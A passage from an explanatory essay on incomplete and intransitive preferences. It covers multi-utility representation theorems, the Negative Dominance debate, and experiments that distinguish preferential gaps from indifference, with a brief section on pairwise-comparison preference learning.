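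Two utility functions are enough to represent the traveller's preferences, one with Bangkok at 0.6 and one with Bangkok at 0.8. A 70% chance of Cardiff is better than Bangkok on the first function and worse on the second, so she has a preference gap between them. Averaging the two functions gives one of Aumann's utility functions. Equal weights put Bangkok at 0.7, and weights of 3/4 on the first function and 1/4 on the second put it at 0.65, but her preferences provide no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

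### Why the theorem holds

With finitely many outcomes, the proof is mostly geometry. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) uses the same approach to prove a more general theorem.

A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. For two lotteries L and M, the difference L − M is a list of numbers that add up to zero. Each number is the change in one outcome's probability when the agent switches from M to L.

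Independence implies that only this difference matters. Suppose L ≽ M, and another pair of lotteries has the same difference, so that L′ − M′ = L − M. Then ½L + ½M′ and ½L′ + ½M are the same lottery. By independence,

½L + ½M′ ≽ ½M + ½M′,

which is the same as

½L′ + ½M ≽ ½M′ + ½M.

Removing the shared half, which the two-way version of independence allows, leaves L′ ≽ M′.

Call a switch acceptable if the agent regards the result as at least as good as what it gave up. Independence also makes any larger or smaller switch in the same direction acceptable. If the switches from M to L and from M′ to L′ are both acceptable, then

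½L + ½L′ ≽ ½M + ½L′ ≽ ½M + ½M′,

so combining them is acceptable too. The acceptable directions therefore form a convex cone, meaning a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

Suppose the agent does not regard lottery L as at least as good as lottery M. Then the direction L − M lies outside the cone. Because the cone is closed and convex, a standard theorem guarantees that a flat surface through the origin separates it from L − M. This means there is a list of numbers u, one per outcome, such that u·d ≥ 0 for every direction d in the cone, but u·(L − M) < 0, where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If we treat the entries of u as utilities, u·(L − M) equals EU(L) − EU(M), so L has a lower expected utility than M. Yet whenever the agent regards one lottery as at least as good as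 another, u gives it at least as high an expected utility.

Let U be the set of all functions that respect the agent's preferences. If L ≽ M, every function in U gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If L ≽ M does not hold, the function we just found is in U and gives L a lower expected utility than M.

For three cities, the directions lie in a plane, because the third number in each list follows from the other two. If preferences are complete, the cone is a half-plane. The traveller's cone is a narrower wedge, with one edge pointing from a 60% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok and the other from Bangkok to an 80% chance of Cardiff. Two functions describe this wedge, one for each edge. With four or more outcomes, the cone can have a curved surface, and then no finite set of functions can describe it.

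### How far the set is unique

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Adding the function with Bangkok at 0.7 to the traveller's two functions doesn't change the preferences they represent, because the new function is an average of those two. If one lottery does at least as well as another on both original functions, it also does at least as well on their average.

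In their uniqueness result, Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone of functions. The cone generated by a set U contains the functions in U, their positive multiples, all constant functions, all sums of these, and the limits of all of these.

None of these additions can change the preferences, but including any other function would. To see why, suppose V contains a function v outside the cone generated by U. Some list of numbers d then separates v from the cone, with u·d ≥ 0 for every u in the cone but v·d < 0. Because the cone contains positive and negative constants, the entries of d must add up to zero, so d is a positive multiple of the difference between two lotteries. The first lottery is at least as good as the second under U but not under V, so U and V represent different preferences.

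When preferences are complete, the cone consists of the functions a·u + b, where u is a single utility function and a is at least zero. The non-constant ones are positive affine transformations of u, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. When preferences are incomplete, the observer can still set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 in every non-constant function. The preferences then fully determine the set of functions. For the traveller, this set consists of every function that gives Bangkok a utility between 0.6 and 0.8.

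### Separate ranges lose information

Giving each outcome a range of utilities may not fully describe such a set. Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences over four outcomes.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise has an expected utility of p on both functions. The agent prefers M to the gamble when p is 0.3 or less, prefers the gamble when p is 0.7 or more, and has neither preference when p is between those values. For N, the range with neither preference is between 0.4 and 0.8. Nau uses comparisons of this kind to define lower and upper bounds on an expected utility.

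The two ranges overlap, so an observer who knew only the ranges couldn't tell how the agent compares M with N. The agent prefers N, which has the higher utility on both functions. If the first function instead gave N a utility of 0.8 and the second gave it 0.4, the ranges wouldn't change, but the agent would have a gap between M and N.

Direct comparisons recover what the ranges lose. Plot u(M) on one axis and u(N) on the other. The ranges allow every point in a rectangle, with u(M) from 0.3 to 0.7 and u(N) from 0.4 to 0.8. Learning that the agent prefers N to M removes the corner where u(N) is below u(M), which is 28% of the rectangle. The observer can then offer a choice between two coin tosses:

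- N on heads and the worst outcome on tails, or
- M on heads and, on tails, a 10% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst.

Both tosses have an expected utility of 0.2 under the first function and 0.4 under the second, so the agent is indifferent between them. This indifference leaves only the points where u(N) = u(M) + 0.1, so the rectangle shrinks to a line segment. The utility of N exceeds that of M by exactly a tenth of the difference between the worst and best outcomes, although the utility of M could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

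In general, each preference the observer learns adds one linear inequality that the utility functions must satisfy, so a finite list of preferences leaves a flat-sided region of possible utility functions. With complete preferences, more answers shrink this region towards a single function. The traveller's preferences are incomplete, so the range for Bangkok will never become narrower than 0.6 to 0.8.

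### Infinitely many outcomes

Dubra and colleagues prove their theorem for any set of outcomes that forms a compact metric space, such as sums of money from $0 to $100. If the sums have no upper limit, the set isn't compact and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Outside such spaces, the axioms may not be enough. A flat surface can always separate a closed cone from a point outside it when there are finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many, this depends on how closeness between lotteries is defined. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) studies preferences that are continuous along every line of mixtures between two lotteries. This condition and independence guarantee that a set of utility functions represents the preferences if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as when the prizes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the dimension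 is uncountable, as when the prize can be any sum of money, an agent could satisfy both conditions and still have preferences that no set of utility functions represents.

A stronger condition does not guarantee a representation either. It requires that, for any given lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good and the set of lotteries at most as good are both closed. The article leaves open whether a still stronger condition, much like the one on converging sequences, would guarantee a representation. Adding an assumption that limits how complicated the ordering can be does guarantee one.

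### When beliefs are incomplete too

In all these examples the agent knows the probabilities. Suppose someone instead offers the traveller a bet that gives her a trip to Cardiff if the home team wins tonight and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise. She may not assign an exact probability to a home win.

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Aumann studied options that give a different lottery depending on an event of this kind. Under their axioms, including completeness, preferences determine one probability for each event and one utility function. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley dropped completeness and replaced the single probability with a set of probabilities, while keeping a single utility function. If the traveller's probabilities for a win run from 0.4 to 0.6, she cannot rank the bet against any known chance of Cardiff between 40% and 60%. An observer could mistake her uncertainty about the team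 for an inability to compare the prizes. The observer can avoid this mistake by offering gambles with stated chances, which removes any gaps in her preferences that come only from her beliefs.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both to be incomplete in 1995, and represented preferences with a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. The geometry is harder in this case. Suppose the set contains two pairs:

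- a 0.2 probability of a win, with Bangkok at 0.2, and
- a 0.8 probability of a win, with Bangkok at 0.8.

A trip to Bangkok if the team wins, and to Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.04 with the first pair and 0.64 with the second, for an average of 0.34. Averaging the expected utilities of every option in this way gives a 0.5 probability of a win, but Bangkok then has a utility of 0.68 if the team wins and 0.32 if it loses. The average of the two pairs is therefore not a pair of the same kind, because the utility of Bangkok now depends on the result of the football match. As a result, the set of pairs is usually not convex, and it may even consist of separate pieces, so the separation argument does not apply directly.

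Nau solves this by first allowing utilities to depend on the event. The resulting set of probability-utility pairs is convex, and the argument works as before. Adding the usual axiom that tastes do not depend on events guarantees only that at least one pair in the set has a utility function that is the same in every event. Nau therefore proposes a stronger axiom, under which pairs of this kind represent all of the agent's preferences.

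Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, suggest treating the cone as the basic description of preferences instead of translating it into probabilities and utilities. The cone can also describe preferences that violate continuity, which a set of expected utilities may be unable to represent.

Even complete preferences don't reveal beliefs without an assumption about tastes. Someone who is indifferent between betting on the home team and betting against it may think the team has a 1/2 probability of winning, or may think the probability is 1/4 and care three times as much about the prize if the team wins. Nau points out that both possibilities lead to exactly the same choices.

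### An objection to independence

All of these representations require independence. Lederman argues that independence is doubtful when preferences are incomplete, and gives the example of a consumer who trades fruit.

The consumer always wants more apples and more oranges, but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and also between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone offers her a coin toss that decides which of the two trades she makes.

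On average, the toss brings her one apple and one orange. Suppose she is risk-neutral and values each extra apple as much as the last, and each extra orange as much as the last. The table uses two possible exchange rates between apples and oranges, with the value of keeping her present fruit set to zero.

| Option | One orange is worth three apples (value in apples) | One apple is worth three oranges (value in oranges) |
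|---|---|---|
| Gain four apples, lose two oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Gain four oranges, lose two apples | 10 | −2 |
| A coin toss between the trades | 4 | 4 |

Compared with keeping her fruit, each trade is better at one rate and worse at the other, but the toss is better at both. If these two functions represent her preferences, she prefers the toss to keeping her fruit.

The consumer prefers the lottery between the two trades to what she already has, even though she prefers neither trade on its own. This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, the principle is uncontroversial, because it only rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of the alternative.

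The conflict doesn't depend on assuming a set of utility functions. Lederman derives it from independence and from how the consumer values gambles on a single fruit. With (4, −2) meaning four more apples and two fewer oranges, the argument goes as follows:

1. A coin toss to win or lose four apples is as good to her as no change, and so is a coin toss to win or lose four oranges.
2. By independence, a coin toss between those two gambles is also as good as no change. It gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) with equal probability.
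3. Add four oranges to the outcome (−4, 0) and four apples to the outcome (0, −4). The lottery is now better than no change, and its outcomes are (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4).
4. The outcomes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) both include four extra oranges, so she values a toss between them the same as (−2, 4). Likewise, she values a toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) the same as (4, −2).
5. By independence, the improved lottery is therefore as good as a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which are the two trades. So she prefers that toss to no change.

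Similar results hold if she is risk-averse in gambles on a single fruit, or if each extra apple matters less to her than the last.

A large enough set of utility functions can avoid the conflict. Lederman shows that the set of all functions that never fall when the consumer gets more fruit satisfies Negative Dominance. But the gaps in her preferences then become enormous. For example, she would have a gap between keeping her fruit and taking a coin toss to win a hundred apples or lose one, because some function in the set assigns great value to the apple she might lose and none to the hundred she might win.

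Lederman instead explores a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and applies independence only when the agent can compare all the outcomes involved. In this theory the consumer is not indifferent between no change and the lottery in step 2, even though that lottery is a coin toss between two gambles that are each as good as no change. People who make Allais's choices also violate independence, but they can point to the security of a guaranteed prize. Lederman sees no such explanation here, and accepts that these violations would need a new justification.

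### The case for giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) probably give the best reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, where they reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days of vacation to a coin toss between two other jobs, one offering $100,000 and 55 days and the other $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the first job to the toss. Yet they might not prefer it to either of the other two jobs on its own.

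Suppose this person's exchange rates run from $1,000 to $4,000 for a day of vacation. At $1,000 a day, the fixed package is worth $195,000 and the toss $180,000. At $4,000 a day, they are worth $300,000 and $270,000. The high-salary package is worth more than the fixed one at the lower rate, and the long-vacation package is worth more than the fixed one at the higher rate, so the person has a gap between the fixed package and each of the other two.

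Francis and Gustafsson argue that people care about money and vacation, and that a ranking of whole packages only summarises these concerns. Negative Dominance requires an agent to care about the summary for its own sake, which they call an "overall-ranking fetish". In the fruit example, likewise, an even chance of gaining four apples outweighs an even chance of losing two, so the consumer's interest in apples favours the toss, as does her interest in oranges.

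Lederman objects that averaging ignores how the gains and losses occur together. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) also averages one apple and one orange, but the consumer either wins both fruits or loses both. Lederman thinks the consumer could reasonably prefer that toss to her present holdings without preferring the toss between the trades. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Lederman adds that it would be strange for her to be unable to decide among both trades and no change, but to have a clear preference once a coin will choose the trade for her. If she doesn't enjoy coin tosses, it is hard to see why the coin would make a difference.

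The tables suggest that she has no preference for either trade because which one is better depends on the exchange rate. At every rate, at least one trade is better than no change, by enough to outweigh any loss from the other. The toss gives her an even chance of each, so she can see that it is worth taking without settling the rate.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe a weaker alternative to Negative Dominance. It requires that, on every acceptable way of completing the agent's preferences, some outcome of the better lottery is preferred to some outcome of the worse one, though these outcomes may differ between completions. The fruit and job examples both satisfy this principle, so someone who gives up Negative Dominance can keep much of what made it attractive. The principle is most natural if a gap in preferences means that it is indeterminate which complete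 ranking is correct, and less convincing if a gap is a definite relation of its own.

Tarsney and colleagues also show that a similar conflict arises in ethics without assuming independence. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better, even if the artist earns slightly more. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In another, both become slightly better-paid artists on heads and bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, but neither of its outcomes is better overall than either outcome of the first. Keeping Negative Dominance therefore requires denying either that better prospects for everyone make a lottery better or that the two lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues present the result mainly as an argument against incomparability.

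Giving up independence makes utilities much harder to recover. Without it, an agent's attitude to switching from one lottery to another can depend on more than the difference between them, so the directions of acceptable switches need not form a cone, and the proof of the multi-utility theorem fails. Lederman looked for a simple utility function, or set of functions, to represent the alternative theory and did not find one.

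## How can a preferential gap be told from indifference?

If one of two options is slightly improved, an agent that was indifferent between them will prefer the improved one, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Telling the two apart takes several related questions, and usually a way for the agent to respond other than picking an option.

The traveller with a preferential gap between Bangkok and a gamble with a 70% chance of Cardiff might pick Bangkok if she has to choose, but she might also pick it if she preferred it or were exactly indifferent. As Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, choices straightforwardly reveal preferences only if the observer assumes that the preferences are complete.

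Repeating the question doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes one way an undecided agent might respond. The agent first draws an answer at random from "first option", "second option" and "undecided". If it draws "undecided" but has to pick, with probability q it keeps drawing until it gets a definite answer, and otherwise it tosses a fair coin. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%. The agent will pick the first option 60% of the time if q is 0, and 75% of the time if q is 1. An agent that is never undecided could also pick the first option at either rate.

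### The sweetening test

The sweetening test, which philosophers also call the small-improvement argument, has three steps:

1. Find two options x and y between which the agent has no preference.
2. Improve x slightly, and check that the agent prefers the improved version, x⁺, to x.
3. Ask the agent to compare x⁺ with y.

If the agent were indifferent between x and y, then x⁺ ≻ x and x ∼ y would imply x⁺ ≻ y. So if it also has no preference between x⁺ and y, it was not indifferent between x and y.

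The traveller's gap runs from 60% to 80%, so she has no preference between Bangkok and either a 70% or a 71% chance of Cardiff, even though she prefers the 71% chance to the 70% chance. Another traveller, whose utility for Bangkok is exactly 0.7, is indifferent between Bangkok and the 70% chance, and takes the gamble at 71%.

Passing the test is evidence of a gap, but failing it does not prove indifference, because the improvement may have been too large. If the experimenter starts at 79% and raises the chance to 81%, the first traveller will prefer the gamble, even though she had a gap at 79%.

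Noise can hide the effect of a small improvement. Suppose the indifferent traveller chooses according to the logit model, with a noise level of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. She will take the 71% gamble only 55% of the time, and an experimenter would need about 800 repeated choices to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split. At 75%, she will take the gamble 73% of the time, and about 35 choices are enough.

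Even with unlimited data, choice frequencies may not be enough to tell the two travellers apart. Suppose the traveller with the gap settles each forced choice by drawing a utility for Bangkok at random between 0.6 and 0.8. She will then take the gamble 55% of the time when the chance of winning is 71%, and 75% of the time when it is 75%, almost exactly as the noisy traveller does. The sweetening test therefore works best when the agent can express a lack of preference directly.

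Coarse perception causes a different kind of error. In 1956 Duncan Luce described a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but may strongly prefer the first to the last. This drinker's indifference isn't transitive, so the reasoning behind the sweetening test fails.

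The second step partly protects against this, because the agent has to notice the improvement. But 71% is easy to compare with 70%, since only one number differs, while a gamble is harder to compare with a city. Someone with complete preferences could notice the improvement from 70% to 71% and still miss a small difference in value between the gamble and the city. An experimenter can check by making the improvement larger until a preference appears. A range of one or two percentage points might well come from coarse perception, but the traveller's range of 20 points is harder to explain that way.

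### Choices from several menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to distinguish a gap from indifference using choices alone. The observer must know every option the agent would accept from each menu. In the model that Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, calls undominated choice, the agent accepts

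C(A) = {x in A : no y in A has y ≻ x},

that is, every option in the menu A that isn't worse than some other option in A. The table applies this rule to the two travellers.

| Menu | Accepted by the indifferent traveller | Accepted by the traveller with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, 70% gamble | Both | Both |
| 70% gamble, 71% gamble | 71% gamble | 71% gamble |
| Bangkok, 71% gamble | 71% gamble | Both |
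| All three | 71% gamble | Bangkok and the 71% gamble |

Only the last two menus distinguish the travellers. Under the standard weak axiom of revealed preference, if an agent would accept both x and y from one menu, it would accept either both or neither from any other menu that contains them. The traveller with the gap violates this axiom. She accepts both Bangkok and the 70% gamble when they are the only options, but when the 71% gamble is also available, she rejects the 70% gamble and still accepts Bangkok.

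Eliaz and Ok therefore use a weaker axiom. Lombardi (2007) connects it to choices in which no accepted option is worse than another available one, and every rejected option is worse than some accepted one. The traveller's choices meet both conditions, because she rejects only the 70% gamble, which is worse than the 71% gamble.

An agent that is indifferent between x and y must rank every other option the same way against both. Any option z that the agent prefers to x but not to y is therefore evidence of a gap, even if z isn't an improved version of x or y. If no such option exists, and no option is worse than one but not the other, the menus can't reveal the gap.

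This method requires data on every option the agent would accept from each menu, but forced choices between pairs record only one pick. The method also assumes that indifference is transitive, so it would classify Luce's coffee drinker as having preferential gaps.

Gerasimou had 273 people choose from 50 menus of gift-card pairs. They could select more than one option, and some could also avoid choosing, at a small cost. Gerasimou then found the model of stable preferences that came closest to each person's choices. For 56% of subjects, one of the models was within 10% of a perfect fit. Ordinary utility maximisation was the best match for 34% of all subjects, and models with incomplete preferences for 22%. For nearly two thirds of this second group, the estimated preferences contained both gaps and indifferences, and their choices distinguished the two. No model fitted the other 44% of subjects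 that closely, so the study does not settle how common gaps are.

### Paying to postpone

In a 2006 experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between lotteries. They took a person to have a preferential gap if the person would pay a small price to postpone, according to Cailloux and Destercke's summary in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017). An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since the options are equally good and waiting won't change that.

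Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues used a similar idea in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). People chose between headsets, and some of them could pay a small cost to defer a choice to the end of the experiment. About 35% did so at least once. People also chose more consistently when they could defer than when they had to choose.

People may also pay to postpone a choice for other reasons. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, list unstable preferences, a liking for flexibility and the chance to learn more about the options. Someone with complete preferences has a good reason to wait if they expect to find out tomorrow which headset is more comfortable.

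### Choosing to randomise

An agent that can't compare two options might prefer to let chance decide. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in *Ranges of Randomization* with a modified price list. In one question, students compared a coin toss for $20 or nothing with a guaranteed sum that rose from row to row. In every row, they could take either option or choose the probability of getting each one.

Such a list sweetens one option row by row while the other stays fixed. Someone who maximises expected utility can be indifferent in at most one row, and has no reason to randomise in any other. But 72% of the 148 students in the analysis randomised in more than one row of this question. The range in which they randomised ran on average from $5.30 to $11.90 and covered about half of the rows. Only 21% of students reported no such range in any of the three questions of this kind.

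Agranov and Ortoleva also found that reporting a range was connected with switching back and forth in ordinary price lists, which researchers usually treat as carelessness. Of the 51 students who switched repeatedly in an ordinary list, 45 (88%) reported a range in the modified lists, compared with 72 of the 97 (74%) who never switched repeatedly. The difference is modest, but some of the repeated switchers may have been randomising in their heads. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite experiments by Soo Hong Chew and colleagues, who split repeated switching into two kinds. One was associated with choosing options that were worse in every respect, which suggests mistakes, and the other with deliberate randomising.

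A person can randomise without having a preferential gap. They may have complete preferences and like a mixture of two lotteries more than either one. Economists call such preferences convex. They violate independence, but some versions of rank-dependent utility allow them. Other people may randomise to avoid feeling responsible for a bad outcome. Noise may also play a part, though Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that it explains most of the ranges, since the chosen probabilities usually changed in an orderly way down the list.

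Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for people who randomise for some reason other than a preference for randomising. Their subjects chose between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents and lotteries with known chances. About half chose in a pattern that conflicts with complete preferences, assuming that mixing two options with the same sure prospect doesn't change their ranking. According to the paper, probability weighting, mistakes and intransitive indifference can't explain the pattern.

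Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much people would pay to randomise. They interpreted a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences, because someone who strictly prefers a mixture should pay at least a little for it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer drew the same conclusion from a willingness to pay to postpone the choice. The two criteria are compatible, because postponing a choice may give someone time to form a preference, while a coin toss only ends the decision. But an observer has to know what the person expects to get for a payment in order to interpret it.

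### Ruling out a taste for mixtures

Halevy and colleagues tested directly for convex preferences. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. Subjects compared each bet with lotteries whose chances of winning were known, and gave the range of chances over which they wanted to randomise between the bet and the lottery. They could also randomise between the two bets.

Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. If this person has complete and convex preferences, the answers lead to a contradiction:

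1. At 55%, the person likes an even mixture of the left bet and a 55% lottery at least as much as the 55% lottery. The same is true of the right bet.
2. With convex preferences, an even mixture of those two mixtures must also be at least as good as the 55% lottery.
3. That combination consists of a quarter left bet, a quarter right bet and half the 55% lottery. One of the two bets always wins, so the overall chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525, whichever shape is larger.
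4. The person must therefore like a 52.5% chance at least as much as a 55% chance of the same prize, which is absurd.

If preferences can be incomplete, there is no contradiction, because choosing the mixture in the first step shows only that the person doesn't prefer the lottery to the mixture.

Subjects randomised between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32% of those rounds, convex preferences in 38%, and neither in the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues attribute that 30% to incomplete preferences and regard it as a lower bound, because someone with a gap may also give answers that happen to fit a complete preference. However, some of the answers that fitted neither could be mistakes, or violations of the weak form of transitivity that the test assumes.

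Two pairs of shapes give more direct evidence that gaps differ from indifference. One pair was squares and the other was rectangles with almost the same areas. Subjects picked the larger shape about equally often, in 58% of rounds with squares and 55% with rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave at least one range in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% with rectangles. Squares can be compared by one length, but comparing rectangles requires weighing height against width. These gaps come from beliefs about which shape is larger, since everyone presumably wanted to win the prize.

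Some evidence does not support treating mixtures as signs of gaps. *Motivating Mixtures*, by Adeney, reports a later experiment in which fewer than 15% of observations fitted a strict taste for mixtures, while about 75% fitted strict preferences with noise. If noise matters that much, many of the ranges in price lists may come from people with complete preferences.

### Asking people directly

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people recruited online to compare pairs of gambles. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The gambles were on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

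To give subjects a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti fed the answers into an algorithm that estimated each person's preferences and chose a gamble for them in a new question. The algorithm ignored questions that people said they couldn't answer. Halevy and colleagues object that this method does not guarantee honest answers, and that people who want to randomise have no way to convey this preference to the algorithm.

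In all, 39% of subjects reported a gap at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Several results suggest that they understood the difference between the two answers:

- When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.
- The gambles they couldn't rank differed more in their payments than the gambles they ranked the same.
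- When the experimenters hid a different payment in each gamble, 36% of a new group said they didn't know. When both gambles contained the same hidden payment and were otherwise identical, only 3% did.

Uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause. In versions with known probabilities, 37% of subjects still reported a gap.

Nielsen and Rigotti also examined what happened when a gamble that someone couldn't rank against a reference gamble was replaced by one at least as good in both events. If the person then had a strict preference, it favoured the better gamble 87% of the time. This resembles a sweetening test, but the figure was 89% for gambles that people had ranked the same, so the result doesn't distinguish being unable to rank two gambles from being indifferent between them. The calculation also leaves out people who still couldn't rank the better gamble, who are the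 ones that matter for the sweetening test.

The same subjects also faced every pair without the last two answers. When they had stated a strict preference earlier, they picked the other gamble 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. But each person had about 45 chances to reverse a strict preference. If everyone had complete preferences and a 7% chance of reversing each one by mistake, 96% would reverse at least one.

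Better evidence is that people reversed themselves more often on the questions where more people said they didn't know, with a correlation of about 0.8. This fits hidden gaps, although noise would produce a similar pattern if people often do both when two gambles are about equally good. Forcing people to choose also made their answers less coherent, with 4.0% of forced choices violating transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when the other answers were available.

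### What forced choices cost a learner

Developers of automated decision systems often learn what people want by asking them to choose between pairs of options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what this method misses when a person has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options. These rankings can disagree, as in a multi-utility representation.

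Someone might not have a decisive answer because of either conflict or indifference. In conflict, strong priorities favour opposite options, as when the person must choose whether a runaway trolley kills their mother or 1,000 strangers. In indifference, no priority gives much reason to choose either option, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

The standard learning models are random utility models, which treat indecision as noise. If the person answers both questions at random, such a model gives the two options in each pair equal scores. This implies that the mother is worth exactly 1,000 strangers, so the model predicts that the person would rather save 2,000 strangers than her, though the person may feel just as torn as before. The sweetening test is designed to catch this mistake.

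Flanigan and Si simulated a learner that asks the most informative questions it can. When the simulated people resolved conflicts in ways that violated the learner's assumptions, for instance at random or by always following one priority, its accuracy fell sharply by some measures but only modestly by others. The learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if they could not say whether the cause was conflict or indifference.

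If the traveller picks Bangkok over a 70% chance of Cardiff, the observer learns only that at least one of her utility functions puts Bangkok at 0.7 or higher. If she also reports feeling conflicted, the observer learns that some of her functions put Bangkok above 0.7 and others below. If she instead reports indifference, the observer learns that they all put it at exactly 0.7.

These results come from simulated people who report their indecision accurately. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reported gaps in only 3% of comparisons between simple gambles, so a learner would probably gain little on questions that easy. It would have more to gain on their deliberately complicated comparisons, where about half of subjects said they didn't know.

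### What would establish a gap

The best case for a gap would combine the sweetening test with checks on each rival explanation. For the traveller, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Let her choose Bangkok, choose the gamble, say that she finds them exactly equal, or say that she can't rank them. Her answers should affect what she gets.
2. Vary the chance of Cardiff in both directions from 70%, and repeat the questions on different days. With a gap, she should remain unable to rank the options over a wide range, and the range should stay in roughly the same place.
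3. Check that she reliably prefers the higher chance when two of the gambles appear together.
4. Repeat the test with options that look different but involve no trade-off, such as two gambles on Cardiff that state their chances in different ways. If she is just as insensitive to improvements there, coarse perception or noise is a better explanation.
5. Offer her a coin toss between Bangkok and the gamble for a small fee. If she pays, she may have a taste for mixtures instead of a gap.

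The second and fourth steps matter most, because complete preferences have difficulty explaining a wide range that appears only when the options involve a trade-off. Stating the probabilities also rules out uncertainty about the odds as the cause. If her range narrows after she has time to think or read about Bangkok, she had a gap that reflection could partly close. A gap that remains is better evidence that her values themselves don't determine how the options compare.

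## What can be recovered when preferences are intransitive?

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function fits its preferences. A function that compares two options at a time can still fit them, and choices between lotteries determine that function except for its unit.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

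- x is very intelligent, plain and well off.
- y is intelligent, very good-looking and poor.
- z is fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* reports that 17 of the students preferred partner x to y, y to z, and z to x. In each comparison, they chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria.

A utility function for these students would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which would make u(x) greater than itself. The sets of utility functions that describe incomplete preferences can't represent these students' preferences either. If every function in a set ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every function also ranks x at least as high as z, but the students prefer z to x.

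### Comparing outcomes in pairs

*Nontransitive measurable utility* (Fishburn, 1982) represents intransitive preferences by replacing the utility of a single outcome with a function φ(x, y), which measures the agent's net preference for x over y. The function is positive if the agent prefers x, negative if it prefers y, and zero if it is indifferent. Swapping the outcomes reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y).

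To compare lotteries L and M, draw an outcome from each independently and take the average of φ:

φ(L, M) = the sum over all i and j of pᵢ·qⱼ·φ(oᵢ, oⱼ),

where L gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives outcome oⱼ with probability qⱼ. The agent prefers L if the result is positive. Mathematicians call a function with the sign-reversing property skew-symmetric, and one that averages over both lotteries in this way bilinear, so the theory's full name is skew-symmetric bilinear utility.

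Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The formula then gives EU(L) − EU(M), which is positive exactly when L has the higher expected utility.

The agent's preferences determine φ up to a positive multiple. There is no zero to choose, because φ(x, x) = 0 already fixes it.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that such a function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy three conditions:

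- Continuity: a small enough change to two lotteries never removes a strict preference between them.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers both L and M to N, it prefers every mixture of L and M to N. The same holds for lotteries worse than N, and for weak preferences.
- Symmetry: suppose q is exactly as good as an even chance of p or r, and a 60% chance of p and 40% chance of r is exactly as good as an even chance of p or q. The agent must then still be indifferent in the second comparison if p and r change places. The same applies to probabilities other than 60%.

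Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry is a testable claim or little more than a convention. The theory also counts every absence of preference as indifference, so it can't describe preferential gaps.

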